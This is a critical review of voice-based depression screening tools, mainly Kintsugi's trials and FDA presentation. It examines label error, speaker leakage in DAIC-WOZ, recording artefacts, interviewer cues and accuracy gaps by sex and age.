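Agreement is much better with a structured interview. *A pilot randomized trial comparing face-to-face and internet-based unified transdiagnostic treatment* cites a kappa of 0.69 for depressive disorders when patients had the SCID twice. *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression*, a German study of speech, reports a kappa of 0.84, but its second rater watched a video of the same interview, so that figure does not reflect changes in patients' answers from one day to another.

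In its November 2025 presentation to FDA advisers, *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, Kintsugi confused the two kinds of interview. It attributed the field trials' kappa of 0.28 to the SCID-5 and put the lower bound for a perfect model at 75% sensitivity and 75% specificity. The slides do not show how Kintsugi got these figures, but a simple calculation gives a similar result. If half the participants are depressed, and each interview is right with probability s, independently of the other, then kappa = (2s − 1)². A kappa of 0.28 gives s = 0.76, so even a model that was always right would match the interview only 76% of the time. With the kappa of 0.69 reported for the SCID, it would match 92% of the time. Imperfect interviews therefore explain much less of a voice tool's error than the slides imply.

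### Kintsugi's interview studies

Kintsugi registered three studies that compared its software with a SCID interview. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Study* describes a small pilot, and its *Kintsugi Voice Device Pilot Study* describes a larger one. MedPath's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study* describes the pivotal study, the main trial meant to support an FDA application. All three were remote and enrolled adults in the United States.

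| | California pilot | 500-person pilot | Pivotal study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 132 enrolled | Up to 500 | Up to 1,000 |
| Intended mix | Half with depression, anxiety or both | About half depressed | Not stated |
| Speech analysed | The SCID interview itself | Answers to three prompts | Not stated |
| Order | Random: questionnaires or SCID first | Questionnaires, recording, then SCID | Not stated |

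Testing a tool on recordings of the SCID interview makes the test too easy. Interviewers ask follow-up questions when a patient reports low mood and move on when the patient doesn't, so the length and rhythm of the answers can reveal the diagnosis. The 500-person pilot avoided this by recording speech before the interview. But participants had just spent about 15 minutes on questionnaires, including the PHQ-9, and thinking about their symptoms may have affected how they sounded. Randomising the order of the questionnaires and the recording, as the California pilot did, would have shown whether it had.

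The 500-person pilot nevertheless had the most informative design for studying label error. Each participant was to have a PHQ-9 total, a voice result and a SCID diagnosis from the same day, which are the data needed to replace the invented numbers in the table above with real ones. MedPath's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pilot Study* lists accuracy against both the SCID and the PHQ-9 among the planned outcomes.

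The pivotal study required participants to report some disruption to daily life, such as missed appointments or trouble concentrating, so those without depression would have resembled the people clinicians find hard to diagnose. Its main target was less demanding. Kintsugi aimed for lower bounds of at least 70% for both sensitivity and specificity, but counted only people for whom the device gave a result, and compared them with a "high diagnostic confidence" reference standard. If that standard left out people with uncertain diagnoses, the main figures would exclude them as well as people for whom the device gave no result. People with mild or borderline depression would probably be the most affected.

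Kintsugi's slides list an indeterminate rate of 35%. If 500 of the 1,000 participants were depressed and the device gave results for 65% of each group, 325 people would remain in each group. The device would then need to classify about 75% of each group correctly to keep the lower confidence bound above 70%. The protocol's secondary outcomes provided some safeguards by covering all adjudicated cases that had a result and the share of people without one.

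The listings for the three studies contain no results. Kintsugi told the FDA's advisers that a prospective, double-blind pivotal study had validated its software against the SCID-5, but its slides give no sensitivity or specificity from that study. The public DAM data contain questionnaire totals but no SCID diagnoses, so outsiders cannot use them to check the software against the SCID. TrialX's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study* still listed the study as recruiting in May 2026, three months after Kintsugi closed.

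### Other conditions that change the voice

Even a perfect SCID diagnosis would not show that a tool responds specifically to depression, because Parkinson's disease, laryngitis and heavy smoking can also alter the voice. The California pilot excluded people with Parkinson's, multiple sclerosis, stroke and other disorders that "may lead to false signal of depression or anxiety". The later studies excluded anyone who had ever had a stroke, dementia or a traumatic brain injury, anyone whose speech was impaired by neurological disease or a voice disorder, and anyone who smoked, or used to smoke, more than 20 cigarettes a day on average.

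These exclusions make sense in a study of whether depression is detectable in the voice at all, but they are a problem for a screening tool, because a clinic's patients include smokers and people recovering from strokes. Depression is common after a stroke and in Parkinson's disease, so some of the people who most need screening would receive a score whose error rate nobody had measured in patients like them.

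Anxiety is a different problem because the studies did not exclude it. The California pilot put depression and anxiety in the same group, and DAM scores both conditions from the same recording. According to the FDA, an adviser at the November 2025 meeting asked how objective measures could distinguish similar symptoms. Kintsugi's Grace Chang replied that acoustic biomarkers capture physiological differences between conditions and that blinded trials had validated them against structured interviews. A trial can validate a tool for depression without showing that it distinguishes depression from anxiety. Suppose that, of 900 people without depression, 100 have an anxiety disorder, and a tool wrongly flags 60 of them and 200 of the other 800. Its overall specificity is 71%, but its specificity among anxious people is 40%. Kintsugi collected anxiety scores in the 500-person pilot and could have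 calculated specificity among anxious people, but the registered outcomes include no such analysis.

Medication could mislead a model in the same way. Many people with high PHQ-9 totals take antidepressants or sedatives, and a model might learn how these drugs affect speech. It would then tend to flag recovered patients who still took the drugs and miss depressed people who had never been treated, whom screening is meant to find. The 500-person pilot recorded participants' medicines, so Kintsugi could also have checked for this.

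Fatigue is the hardest to separate from depression because it is a symptom of depression, and researchers cannot exclude tired people without losing many depressed ones. Maran and colleagues call for studies that follow people over time to find out whether changes in speech reflect depression, anxiety, fatigue or a person's usual way of talking.

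## Pooled accuracy, and the test designs that inflate it

Voice models look almost as accurate as the PHQ-9 in one average of the published research, but much less accurate in another. Maran and colleagues pooled results from 105 studies and got a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 83%, but they got 63% and 60% when they averaged the same body of research differently. The PHQ-9 reaches 85% on both measures against clinical interviews, whereas most of the voice studies measured agreement with a self-report questionnaire.

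### Best results and worst results

The two pairs of figures differ because most teams test more than one model. A team may try several algorithms and sets of speech features on the same recordings and publish all the results. Maran and colleagues took the highest and lowest value of each measure from each study and averaged the highs and lows separately. Earlier reviews usually used only the highest values. One of them, covering eight deep-learning studies, put accuracy at 87%.

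| Measure | Average of highest results | Range | Average of lowest results | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84% (81 studies) | 25–100% | 63% (64 studies) | 0–98% |
| Specificity | 83% (47 studies) | 33–100% | 60% (34 studies) | 3–94% |
| Accuracy | 81% (86 studies) | 29–99% | 66% (65 studies) | 23–94% |

The "best" row of figures may not describe any real model. Suppose a study includes one model with 90% sensitivity and 50% specificity, and another with 50% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Its highest sensitivity and highest specificity are both 90%, although neither model achieved both. Fewer than half of the studies reported specificity, so the average sensitivity and average specificity also come partly from different studies. Most importantly, a team identifies its best model only after seeing the results, so some of that model's advantage is luck that won't recur with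 new patients.

The worst results don't predict performance in a clinic either. Some of them will come from simple methods that a team included for comparison, and nobody would sell a model with a sensitivity of zero.

The results also vary widely. Maran and colleagues estimated that 99.9% of the variation in sensitivity reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. The confidence interval around the 84%, from 81% to 86%, therefore shows how precisely they know the average, not what a new clinic should expect. To explain the variation, they compared studies by algorithm, speech features, speaking task, dataset, language, age and sample size, but found few clear differences. They also compared validation methods, such as a single held-out test set or repeated splitting, but these categories don't show whether the same person's voice appeared in both the training and the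 test data.

Two reviewers rated 50 of the 105 studies (47.6%) at high risk of bias in at least one of four areas: the participants, the model, the reference standard and the analysis. Only 23 studies clearly analysed everyone they had enrolled. The reviewers used a checklist adapted from one for conventional diagnostic tests. Maran and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't properly cover the biases specific to AI, so the true share of unreliable studies may be higher.

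### The DAIC-WOZ interviews

A third of the studies used DAIC-WOZ, the collection of 189 interviews with PHQ-8 labels, so any flaw in it affects the pooled figures. "WOZ" stands for Wizard of Oz, because a person in another room controlled what Ellie, the virtual interviewer, said. The operator chose from 191 prepared prompts, which included questions about sleep and lifestyle, sympathetic remarks and requests to say more (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026, *When Consistency Becomes Bias*). Each interview lasted 5 to 20 minutes. Of the 189 participants, 56 scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8.

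The official version divides the interviews into 107 for training, 35 for choosing a model's settings (development), and 47 for the final test. With 47 people, one changed answer moves accuracy by about two percentage points. Ratios reported by Maran and colleagues imply that about 38% of the women in the corpus and 22% of the men are depressed, so a model that had learned only to tell women's voices from men's would do better than guessing.

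*Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) excludes ten recorded sessions with documented problems and describes the corpus as small, noisy and vulnerable to leakage, in which information about the test data gets into training.

Researchers have since extended the collection to 275 interviews, called E-DAIC, but papers differ on how many of its participants are depressed. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, count 66. The results in Ishikawa and Duke (2026), *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, add up to 86. Watawana and colleagues corrected several yes-or-no labels that contradicted the PHQ scores, which may account for part of the gap. Two papers can therefore report results on E-DAIC using different labels for the same participants.

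### The same voices in training and test data

Researchers can easily cause leakage by accident. Because 189 interviews is a small dataset, they often cut each interview into many short clips. If they then split the clips randomly into training and test sets, most speakers end up in both, and a model can recognise a voice and repeat the label it learned for that person.

Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured how accuracy changes when the same speakers appear in both the training and test data. They cut the DAIC-WOZ interviews into 6,545 clips of participants' speech and set aside 38 people, using half of those people's clips (714) as the test set. In one condition, the models trained on 5,117 clips from the other 151 people. In the other, the researchers replaced 714 of these training clips with the test speakers' remaining clips. The test set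 and the amount of training data stayed the same, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the speaker overlap.

| Model | Accuracy, speakers also in training | Accuracy, new speakers | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, network frozen | 76.75% | 54.06% | 95.94% |
| wav2vec 2.0, network adjusted | 97.65% | 58.74% | 90.95% |
| The same, trained to hide the speaker's identity | 94.78% | 62.36% | 67.25% |
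| wav2vec 2.0 using all layers, network adjusted | 98.31% | 70.31% | 94.96% |
| XLS-R with eGeMAPS measures, network adjusted | 66.99% | 58.68% | 4.62% |

The last column shows how often each system also identified which of the 38 people was speaking, when trained on their other clips. Guessing would be right 2.6% of the time. The models that identified speakers well were also the ones with very high accuracy on depression. The system that could barely tell speakers apart gained only about eight points from the overlap. Since each participant gave one interview, the models may have recognised the room or the microphone as well as the voice.

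Penalising a model for revealing who was speaking cut speaker identification from 91% to 67% but raised accuracy on new speakers by less than four points.

An accuracy of 58.74% is probably about 4 points better than giving every test clip the same answer. Always answering "not depressed" would be right for 133 of the 189 people in the corpus, or 70%, and none of the twelve set-ups that Yeh and colleagues tested on new speakers beat that. But 70% is a slightly unfair baseline, because the 714 test clips seem to have been more evenly balanced than the corpus. One model scored exactly 54.76% whether or not it had heard the speakers before, which is what it would score by giving every clip the same answer if 391 of the 714 clips belonged to one group. Its other published score also fits this explanation. Compared with about 55%, the results on new speakers range from slightly worse to about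 16 points better. The models may have found a weak signal, but a test on 38 people can't establish that.

Even in monitoring, where a developer might argue that recognising a returning patient is legitimate, a model that has linked a voice with depression could keep giving the same answer after the patient recovers. DAIC-WOZ can't test for this, because each person has one interview and one label.

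Nobody knows how many published results depend on leakage. Yeh and colleagues cite accuracies of 93.9% and 96.5% from other teams using DAIC-WOZ. These are close to what Yeh and colleagues got when speakers overlapped, but this doesn't prove that the other teams made the same mistake. Ishikawa and Duke cite a review of 66 studies in which at least six had the same person in training and test data, and another 16 described their methods too vaguely to tell. Maran and colleagues' reviewers, however, judged the data split adequate in 96 of their 105 studies.

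### Silence and recording conditions

Even when every test speaker is new, a model can rely on sounds that have nothing to do with the voice. Jouaiti and Ma checked for this in E-DAIC and four collections covering other conditions. They trained the same kind of classifier on three versions of each recording: the full recording, its first second, and only the parts without speech. In 84% of the DAIC recordings, the first second contained no speech, and in many of the rest it contained the experimenter's voice.

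They reported the weighted F1 score. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value in one number:

F1 = 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

Weighted F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the depressed and non-depressed groups, weighted by group size. The scores for DAIC without noise removal were as follows.

| Speech features | First second | Silence only | Whole recording |
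|---|---|---|---|
| 6,373 general sound measures | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| eGeMAPS (88 measures) | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The models scored about as well with silence or a single second of audio as with the whole interview. A tool that ignored the recording would also score well on this measure. In a group of 275 people, 66 of them depressed, always answering "not depressed" gives an F1 of 418 ÷ 484, or 0.86, for the 209 non-depressed people and zero for the depressed people, so the weighted average is 0.66. Four of the nine scores in the table are at or within 0.01 of that average, which suggests that the models learned nothing useful from silence or speech, rather than finding a shortcut in the background noise.

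The scores of 0.74 and 0.75 are higher and might reflect a real artefact, such as a difference in background hum between recording sessions. But the test used about 55 people, too few to be confident about a gap of 0.08. The first second and the whole recording also gave the same score to two decimal places for each of the three feature sets, which is odd because a second of near-silence and a long conversation should produce quite different measurements. A processing fault could explain this match just as well as an artefact could. Jouaiti and Ma say that their study doesn't identify where the predictive cues come from or show that all of the performance is spurious.

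The evidence for recording artefacts is stronger in conditions other than depression. In one study of a widely used Alzheimer's collection, a model reportedly reached almost 100% accuracy from silence alone. In separate tests on recordings of people who stutter, a model could tell from the silent parts where the recording was made, with a weighted F1 of 0.89.

Combining several collections is a common answer to small samples, and it creates a further shortcut. Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, start from the fact that collections contain different shares of depressed people. If a model can tell which collection a recording comes from, it can score everyone from the "more depressed" collection higher. They calculate the AUC that this trick alone would achieve:

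AUC from the collection alone = (pairs where the depressed person's collection has the higher depression rate + half of the pairs where the rates are equal) ÷ all pairs

Suppose a tool is tested on two pooled collections of recordings, one with 50 depressed people out of 100 and the other with 10 out of 100. If it gives everyone in the first collection the same high score and everyone in the second the same low score, its AUC is 0.74, even though it uses no information about anyone's mood. The AUC is the share of pairs of one depressed and one non-depressed person in which the depressed person scores higher, with ties counted as half. There are 8,400 such pairs (60 × 140). In 4,500 of them, the depressed person comes from the first collection and the other from the second, so the depressed person scores higher. In another 3,400, both come from the same collection and tie, which adds 1,700.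 The AUC is therefore (4,500 + 1,700) ÷ 8,400.

The figure is 0.70 for the five real collections that Polak and colleagues combined, which include 590 speakers of English, Italian and Mandarin. Simple models could identify the collection from the sound more than 97% of the time. When the researchers mixed the collections and tested on new speakers, the AUC for depression was between 0.63 and 0.73, depending on the speech features. When they trained on four collections and tested on the fifth, the AUC fell to between 0.43 and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

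Some of that fall must come from real differences between languages and between definitions of depression. To try to isolate the shortcut, the researchers removed people until every collection had the same depression rate, 19%. For WavLM-Base, one of the speech networks, this shrank the gap between the two kinds of test from 0.21 to 0.02. Removing a similar number of people without changing the rates left the gap at 0.21. The two smallest collections had only 10 and 11 depressed people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the fall is hard to explain by sample size or language alone.

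### The interviewer's voice

Many recordings include an interviewer, who can reveal the diagnosis by following up reports of low mood or speaking more gently. Bayrampour and colleagues (2026), in *Using Speech to Develop Multivariable Prediction Models for Major Depressive Disorder*, analysed recordings of SCID-5 interviews with 146 pregnant participants in British Columbia. Nineteen had major depression and 28 had generalised anxiety disorder, including three who had both. The other 102 had no known past or present psychiatric disorder.

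Models trained on the full interviews, which included both voices, had F1 scores of 74–77% for depression. Models trained only on segments that the researchers had confirmed by hand to be the patient's own speech scored 42–45%. For anxiety, the scores fell from 76–80% to 51–65%.

How poor an F1 of 42–45% is depends on how it was calculated. If it refers only to the depressed group, the models could still partly distinguish depressed participants from those with no disorder, since a tool that flagged all 121 people in these two groups would score 27%. If it is an average over both groups, the models had lost that ability, since a tool that flagged nobody would score 46%. With 19 depressed participants, one person changes the sensitivity by five points, so even the better results are imprecise.

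The drop may have occurred because the models had learned from the interviewer, as the comparison suggests. But keeping only the patient's speech may also remove the pause before each answer, and slow answers are one of the more plausible signs of depression. Researchers could separate these explanations by replacing the interviewer's voice with silence, which would preserve the timing of the conversation.

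The accompanying editorial, *Voice of the Patient*, doesn't mention the drop. Its author, Mark Opler, presents the study as a strong case for speech as a biomarker and stresses that the most predictive features, such as pause length, also appear in other populations. Opler works for Clario and holds shares in its parent company, Thermo Fisher Scientific. His argument about pauses is reasonable, but the poor results on the patients' own speech weaken the case considerably.

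Burdisso and colleagues (2024) had already found this problem in DAIC-WOZ. When they trained models on the transcripts, Ellie's prompts alone made it easier to separate depressed from non-depressed participants. Models that saw her prompts relied mostly on the later part of the interview, where she asked more personal questions about mental health, while models that saw only the participant's answers drew on the whole conversation.

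Watawana and colleagues extended the experiment to E-DAIC and to ANDROIDS, a collection of 116 Italian interviews that includes 64 people whom clinicians had diagnosed with depression. They also used text models, so the results don't apply directly to acoustic tools. In ANDROIDS, one model had an average F1 of 0.98 using only the interviewer's words and 0.79 using only the patient's, even though the interviewers had instructions to say as little as possible. In the two English collections, the models concentrated on a few prompts, including "Do you still go to therapy?", which an interviewer asks only after learning that the person has had therapy.

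An acoustic model can detect how long the interviewer talks, how often the speakers alternate and what tone the interviewer uses, even though it doesn't process the words of the questions. A tool that records a consultation and separates the voices imperfectly risks the same problem. The doctor's manner towards a patient already suspected of depression would then affect the score that is supposed to inform the doctor.

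### Small tests and the choice of a winner

A model can score well on a small test set by luck, and trying many models makes a lucky score almost certain. Suppose a team tests 20 models on 56 people, the size of the official E-DAIC test set, and each model's true accuracy is 70%. Chance would typically move each score by about six percentage points. If the models' errors were unrelated, the best of the 20 would score about 81% on average. Models tested on the same people tend to make similar errors, so the inflation is smaller in practice, but the best score is still too high.

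Ishikawa and Duke showed how unstable such rankings are. They built 96 models for E-DAIC from different combinations of sound, video and text, and ranked them twice, once by repeated splits of the 219 people outside the official test set and once on the official test set of 56 people. The model that came first in the repeated splits came 20th in the official test, and the official winner came 41st in the repeated splits. No model made the top three in both rankings. When the researchers simulated new test sets by redrawing from the same 56 people, the official winner came first only 32% of the time. The best score yet on this test is therefore very weak evidence that a model is better than the others.

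The development data pose a similar problem, because researchers use them to choose settings. Watawana and colleagues reported results both on the development set and on people the models had never influenced or been influenced by. For DAIC-WOZ, their text models had these F1 scores, averaged equally over the two groups:

| Text model | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Word-network model, patient's words | 0.85 | 0.59 |
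| Word-network model, interviewer's words | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Longformer, patient's words | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Longformer, interviewer's words | 0.73 | 0.53 |

The researchers had picked each model's best set-up using the development data, and three of the four models scored at least 0.20 lower on the test set. A paper that reported only the development scores would have looked far more impressive, and readers could not have detected the problem.

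One safeguard is nested cross-validation. Researchers hold out part of the data, choose all the settings using only the remainder, test once on the held-out part, and repeat with a different part each time. Only two of the 105 studies in Maran and colleagues' review used it. Reporting every model tried would also help, because readers could see how much better the best model performed than the others.

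The most demanding test of a finished model is to run it on a different collection. Ishikawa and Duke tested a public system for ANDROIDS that combines sound and text and had been 96% accurate on new speakers from that collection. They ran its acoustic part, unchanged, on four others. The AUC was 0.77 on a Chinese collection of 78 people, 0.63 on a second of 62, 0.48 on a third of 36, and 0.52 on the 275 people in E-DAIC. Leakage of voices can't explain the fall, because the system had already been tested on separate speakers. Differences in language, recording equipment or the definition of depression might, and a clinic that bought the system would face all of these.

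### Evidence that the signal is real

Some findings hold across studies and languages. Martínez-Nicolás, Criado and colleagues (2025), in *Speech analysis for detecting depression in older adults*, reviewed 16 studies of people over 55 and found that those with depression consistently spoke more slowly, with longer and more variable pauses. This fits the idea that depression slows speech planning. Results for pitch were inconsistent, as they are in younger adults.

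The model-building studies in that review reported accuracies of 76% to 95%, but their samples were very small. One had four depressed people and 28 healthy ones. An earlier study cited in the review used a database of 1,172 older adults and had a sensitivity of 68.8% and a specificity of 93.8%. Those percentages match 11/16 and 15/16 after rounding, so the test set may have included only a few dozen people.

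*Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a method can work in more than one language. The researchers retrained an acoustic method developed on Italian speech, using the same measurements, on Mandarin recordings from 23 patients with major depression and 29 healthy people. Nobody appeared in both the training and the test data. Across 50 runs with different random starting points, the average F1 was between 82% and 85%, depending on whether participants had answered positive, neutral or negative questions in addition to reading a passage aloud. The headline figure of 89.6% comes from the best run, so the averages are the fairer summary.

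The result matters because a method that depended on flat pitch might well have failed in Mandarin, where pitch changes a word's meaning. But Tao and colleagues had to train a new model on Mandarin speakers, and did not test whether an Italian model would work for them. On the same Mandarin collection, the ANDROIDS system in Ishikawa and Duke's tests had an AUC of 0.48. The two systems differ in design, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a developer can reuse a method in a new language but needs to collect new recordings and test again before relying on a score.

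Tao and colleagues also compared their model's scores with scalp recordings of brain activity from 33 participants as they looked at emotional faces. Higher depression scores were associated with weaker activity in one frequency band, with correlations of about −0.37 to −0.49. They regard this as biological validation of the model. However, they pooled patients and healthy people, and the patients had weaker activity in that band. Any model that separated the two groups would therefore produce a similar correlation, even if it did so by detecting differences in the microphones used. A correlation among the patients alone would be much better evidence.

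A few models have performed better than chance on new datasets without retraining. In *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis*, Gonzalez-Machorro, Reichel and colleagues (2025) trained models on English speakers from the general population and tested them on German speakers with multiple sclerosis, a disease that can itself affect speech. Sensitivity and specificity averaged 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models used features of language as well as sound, so the result isn't purely acoustic. But it is hard to attribute to speaker leakage or the quirks of a single dataset, since the language, patients and recordings all differed. The emotion-trained models of Bhalla and colleagues also reached an AUC of 0.74 to 0.75 on depression interviews not used in their training.

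Acoustic models also have one clear advantage over text models. Their scores depend less on the topic, which would suit a tool that listens to ordinary conversation. Ishikawa and Duke compared parts of each E-DAIC interview in which the participant talked a lot about symptoms with parts in which the same person did not. The text model's estimated probability of depression was 0.42 higher on average in the symptom-heavy parts, while the acoustic model's differed by less than 0.01. A model that had learned nothing would be equally steady, so the finding is useful only alongside proof that the acoustic model can detect depression.

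Large tests on new speakers would settle much of this, but most large datasets belong to companies. The test portion of Kintsugi's public data has 5,353 speakers, nearly all absent from the training data, compared with 38 in the experiment by Yeh and colleagues. The earlier Kintsugi model had a sensitivity of 71.3% and a specificity of 73.5% against the PHQ-9. These are 12.7 and 9.5 points below the averages of the best published results, and roughly midway between the best and the worst.

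## Commercial screening tools: accuracy overall and by sex, age and language

Kintsugi's 71.3% sensitivity and 73.5% specificity come from one of the largest published studies of a commercial voice tool. Mazur and colleagues advertised on Reddit, Craigslist, Facebook and Instagram from February 2021 to July 2022 and paid eligible participants $5. Adults in the United States and Canada filled in the PHQ-9, then spoke in English for at least 25 seconds on their own phone or computer in answer to the question "How was your day?"

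### From 85,530 people to 3,536 results

Of the 85,530 people who enrolled, only 14,898 (17%) were included in the analysis. Staff removed 64,058 for failing at least one eligibility criterion and another 6,574 because their audio files were invalid. The first exclusion is not necessarily a flaw, since paid online surveys attract duplicate and fraudulent entries. The second is more worrying because it removed 31% of otherwise eligible people, and a clinic would still have to assess such patients. If the invalid files included answers that were too short, the study may also have lost some of its most depressed participants, who tend to say less.

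The researchers trained the model on 10,442 people and tested it on the other 4,456. It gave each person a score from 0 to 1. Scores above 0.5631 meant "Signs of Depression Detected" and scores below 0.4449 meant "Signs of Depression Not Detected". The 920 people whose scores fell in between, 21% of those tested, got "Further Evaluation Recommended".

The published percentages imply roughly the following counts. The bottom row is an estimate that assumes depression was as common among people without a result as among those with one.

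| | PHQ-9 of 10 or more | PHQ-9 below 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,150 | 510 |
| Cleared | 463 | 1,413 |
| No result | about 420 | about 500 |

Kintsugi's sensitivity and specificity ignore the bottom row. Including it changes them a good deal, depending on what happens to those people.

| Treatment of the 920 people | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as published | 71% | 74% |
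| Counted as flagged | 77% | 58% |
| Counted as cleared | 57% | 79% |
| Split by tossing a coin | 67% | 69% |

Counting people without a result as flagged is closest to how the company meant the tool to work, because a clinician would assess all of them. Counted this way, the tool would have sent 58% of the test group for assessment. The coin toss roughly estimates how the model would do if it had to answer every time, though it would probably do slightly better. People without a result were 70% female and 36 years old on average, much like the whole sample.

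Mazur and colleagues chose the two thresholds to minimise false positives and false negatives, but do not state which data they used. They describe only two datasets, used to "train and tune the model and evaluate its performance", so they probably set the thresholds on the same 4,456 people they used to measure accuracy. With so many people, this should inflate the measured accuracy by less than a percentage point. Choosing the model's design on the same data could inflate it more.

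Some of the errors were not borderline cases. In the study's supplement, the depressed people the tool missed had an average PHQ-9 score of 14.2, and half scored 13 or more. Those it wrongly flagged averaged 6.1, so many had mild symptoms. Mazur and colleagues argue that missed cases carry little risk because the tool only supplements other screening. That holds if everyone still fills in a questionnaire, but not if a practice uses the voice score to decide who gets one, because the people the tool misses would not be given the questionnaire.

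### Why the tool missed more men

The tool found 74% of depressed women but only 59% of depressed men.

| Group | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 74.0% (71.4–76.5) | 68.9% (66.2–71.4) |
| Men | 59.3% (54.0–64.4) | 83.9% (80.8–86.7) |
| Under 60 | 71.9% (69.5–74.2) | 71.8% (69.6–73.9) |
| 60 and over | 63.4% (54.3–71.9) | 86.8% (81.6–91.0) |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 67.4% (60.7–73.7) | 77.5% (72.8–81.8) |
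| Black or African American | 72.4% (64.0–79.8) | 75.9% (69.3–81.7) |
| Hispanic or Latine | 80.3% (72.6–86.6) | 68.6% (60.1–76.3) |
| White | 70.7% (67.7–73.5) | 72.8% (70.0–75.4) |

Sensitivity in men was just below the 60% to 90% range that Mazur and colleagues give for established questionnaires, although they describe it as within that range.

The tool had lower sensitivity but higher specificity for men than for women. The average of the two measures was almost the same, at 71.5% for women and 71.6% for men, so the tool distinguished depressed from non-depressed people about equally well within each sex. The most likely explanation for the difference in sensitivity and specificity is that men as a group received lower scores, while the same threshold applied to both sexes.

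We can estimate the size of the shift by assuming that the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread and ignoring people without a result. If 74% of depressed women score above the threshold, their average is 0.6 standard deviations above it. We can calculate the other averages the same way.

| | Average of depressed group | Average of non-depressed group | Distance between them |
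|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.6 above threshold | 0.5 below | 1.1 |
| Men | 0.2 above threshold | 1.0 below | 1.2 |

Men score on average 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations lower than women, both among people with depression and among those without it. This leads to more missed cases and fewer false alarms among men.

Mazur and colleagues suggest two causes. Only 27% of the training participants were men, so the model had less data to learn how depressed men sound. It may also have learned to associate a masculine voice with a lower likelihood of depression. The results fit the second cause better. A model trained on too few men should be poor at distinguishing men with depression from men without it, and this one wasn't. The model would also have learned the association from the sample, where about 48% of the women who got a result had a PHQ-9 total of 10 or more, against about 37% of the men.

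Separate thresholds for men and women would fix most of the imbalance. Under the same bell-curve assumption, lowering the men's threshold by 0.4 standard deviations would raise their sensitivity to 74%, but the tool would wrongly flag about 28% of non-depressed men instead of 16%.

With separate thresholds for each sex, about a quarter of men and women would still get the wrong result, because moving a threshold does not make the tool better at distinguishing people with depression from those without it. If men tend to play down their symptoms on the PHQ-9, a threshold tuned to men's PHQ-9 totals would also reflect that underreporting. The clinic would have to tell the software each patient's sex, and the roughly 3% of participants who gave another gender or none are too few to set a separate threshold for them.

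Older people showed the same pattern, with lower sensitivity and higher specificity. The estimate is rough because, judging from the width of the interval, it is based on only about 115 depressed people aged 60 or over. The paper has no separate results for older men. If the effects of age and sex add together, the tool would miss about half of depressed men aged 60 or over.

Differences between ethnic groups are harder to interpret because most of the intervals overlap. Sensitivity was highest and specificity lowest among Hispanic participants, which again looks like a shift in scores. No results appear for Native American or mixed-race participants.

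### The model Kintsugi released

*Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety* (Abramenko, Stein and Vaz, 2026), by three people who worked on Kintsugi's machine-learning team, reports results for DAM, the later model, on 5,353 test speakers. Sensitivity and specificity were both 71.1%, and the AUC was 0.79. These figures include every test speaker, with no indeterminate group, so DAM is probably somewhat better than the earlier model. But they are averages over two tasks, detecting PHQ-9 totals of at least 10 and of at least 15. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that worked best on the test data, which makes the model look slightly better than it is.

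The training sample was more balanced than before, with 41% men and an average age of 45 instead of 37. Abramenko and colleagues don't report accuracy by sex, age or ethnicity, so it isn't clear whether this narrowed the gap in accuracy between men and women.

To test whether DAM responds to words, researchers made synthetic copies of the voices in 590 test recordings and had every copy read the same passage from *Frankenstein*. The AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.69, and with a passage from *1984* it was 0.67. Sensitivity and specificity each fell from 70% to 62%. Some of this loss may come from the copying, which could have smoothed away real pauses and hesitations. The remaining accuracy may partly reflect vocal cues to a person's age and sex.

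DAM's design also suggests that it uses words. A model given only transcripts of people chatting about a favourite holiday, sport or actor reached 68.3%, nearly as good as the 69.7% of a model given only the sound. The team then trained part of DAM to reproduce, from audio, what a language model extracts from the transcript. DAM therefore uses both sound and words, though it doesn't produce a transcript, and Kintsugi's description of it as purely acoustic is misleading.

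DAM's depression and anxiety scores are also almost perfectly correlated (0.999), while people's actual PHQ-9 and GAD-7 totals have a correlation of 0.85. Abramenko and colleagues call this an open question. For a clinician, the anxiety score adds almost nothing to the depression score.

### Smaller studies with higher figures

Three recent studies report better accuracy than Kintsugi's, on far fewer people.

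Videra Health, an American company, tested a model on 275 pregnant and postpartum women. Each woman answered one open-ended question about how she had been feeling, and the model used the words and sound of her answer to predict her score on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale (EPDS), a questionnaire scored from 0 to 30. Videra Health's *From Algorithm to Evidence* (2026) gives a sensitivity of 84.4%, a specificity of 76.9% and an AUC of 0.886 at the standard cut-off. The predicted scores were off by about three points on average.

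A woman asked how she has been feeling may describe her symptoms, so the model's score partly reflects what she says, as a questionnaire's would. That can still be useful, for instance for someone who won't fill in a form. But the company doesn't report accuracy for sound alone, so the result doesn't show that depression can be detected from the sound of a voice. The company also notes that the women were volunteers recruited online, mostly in the United States, and that the study had no clinical diagnoses.

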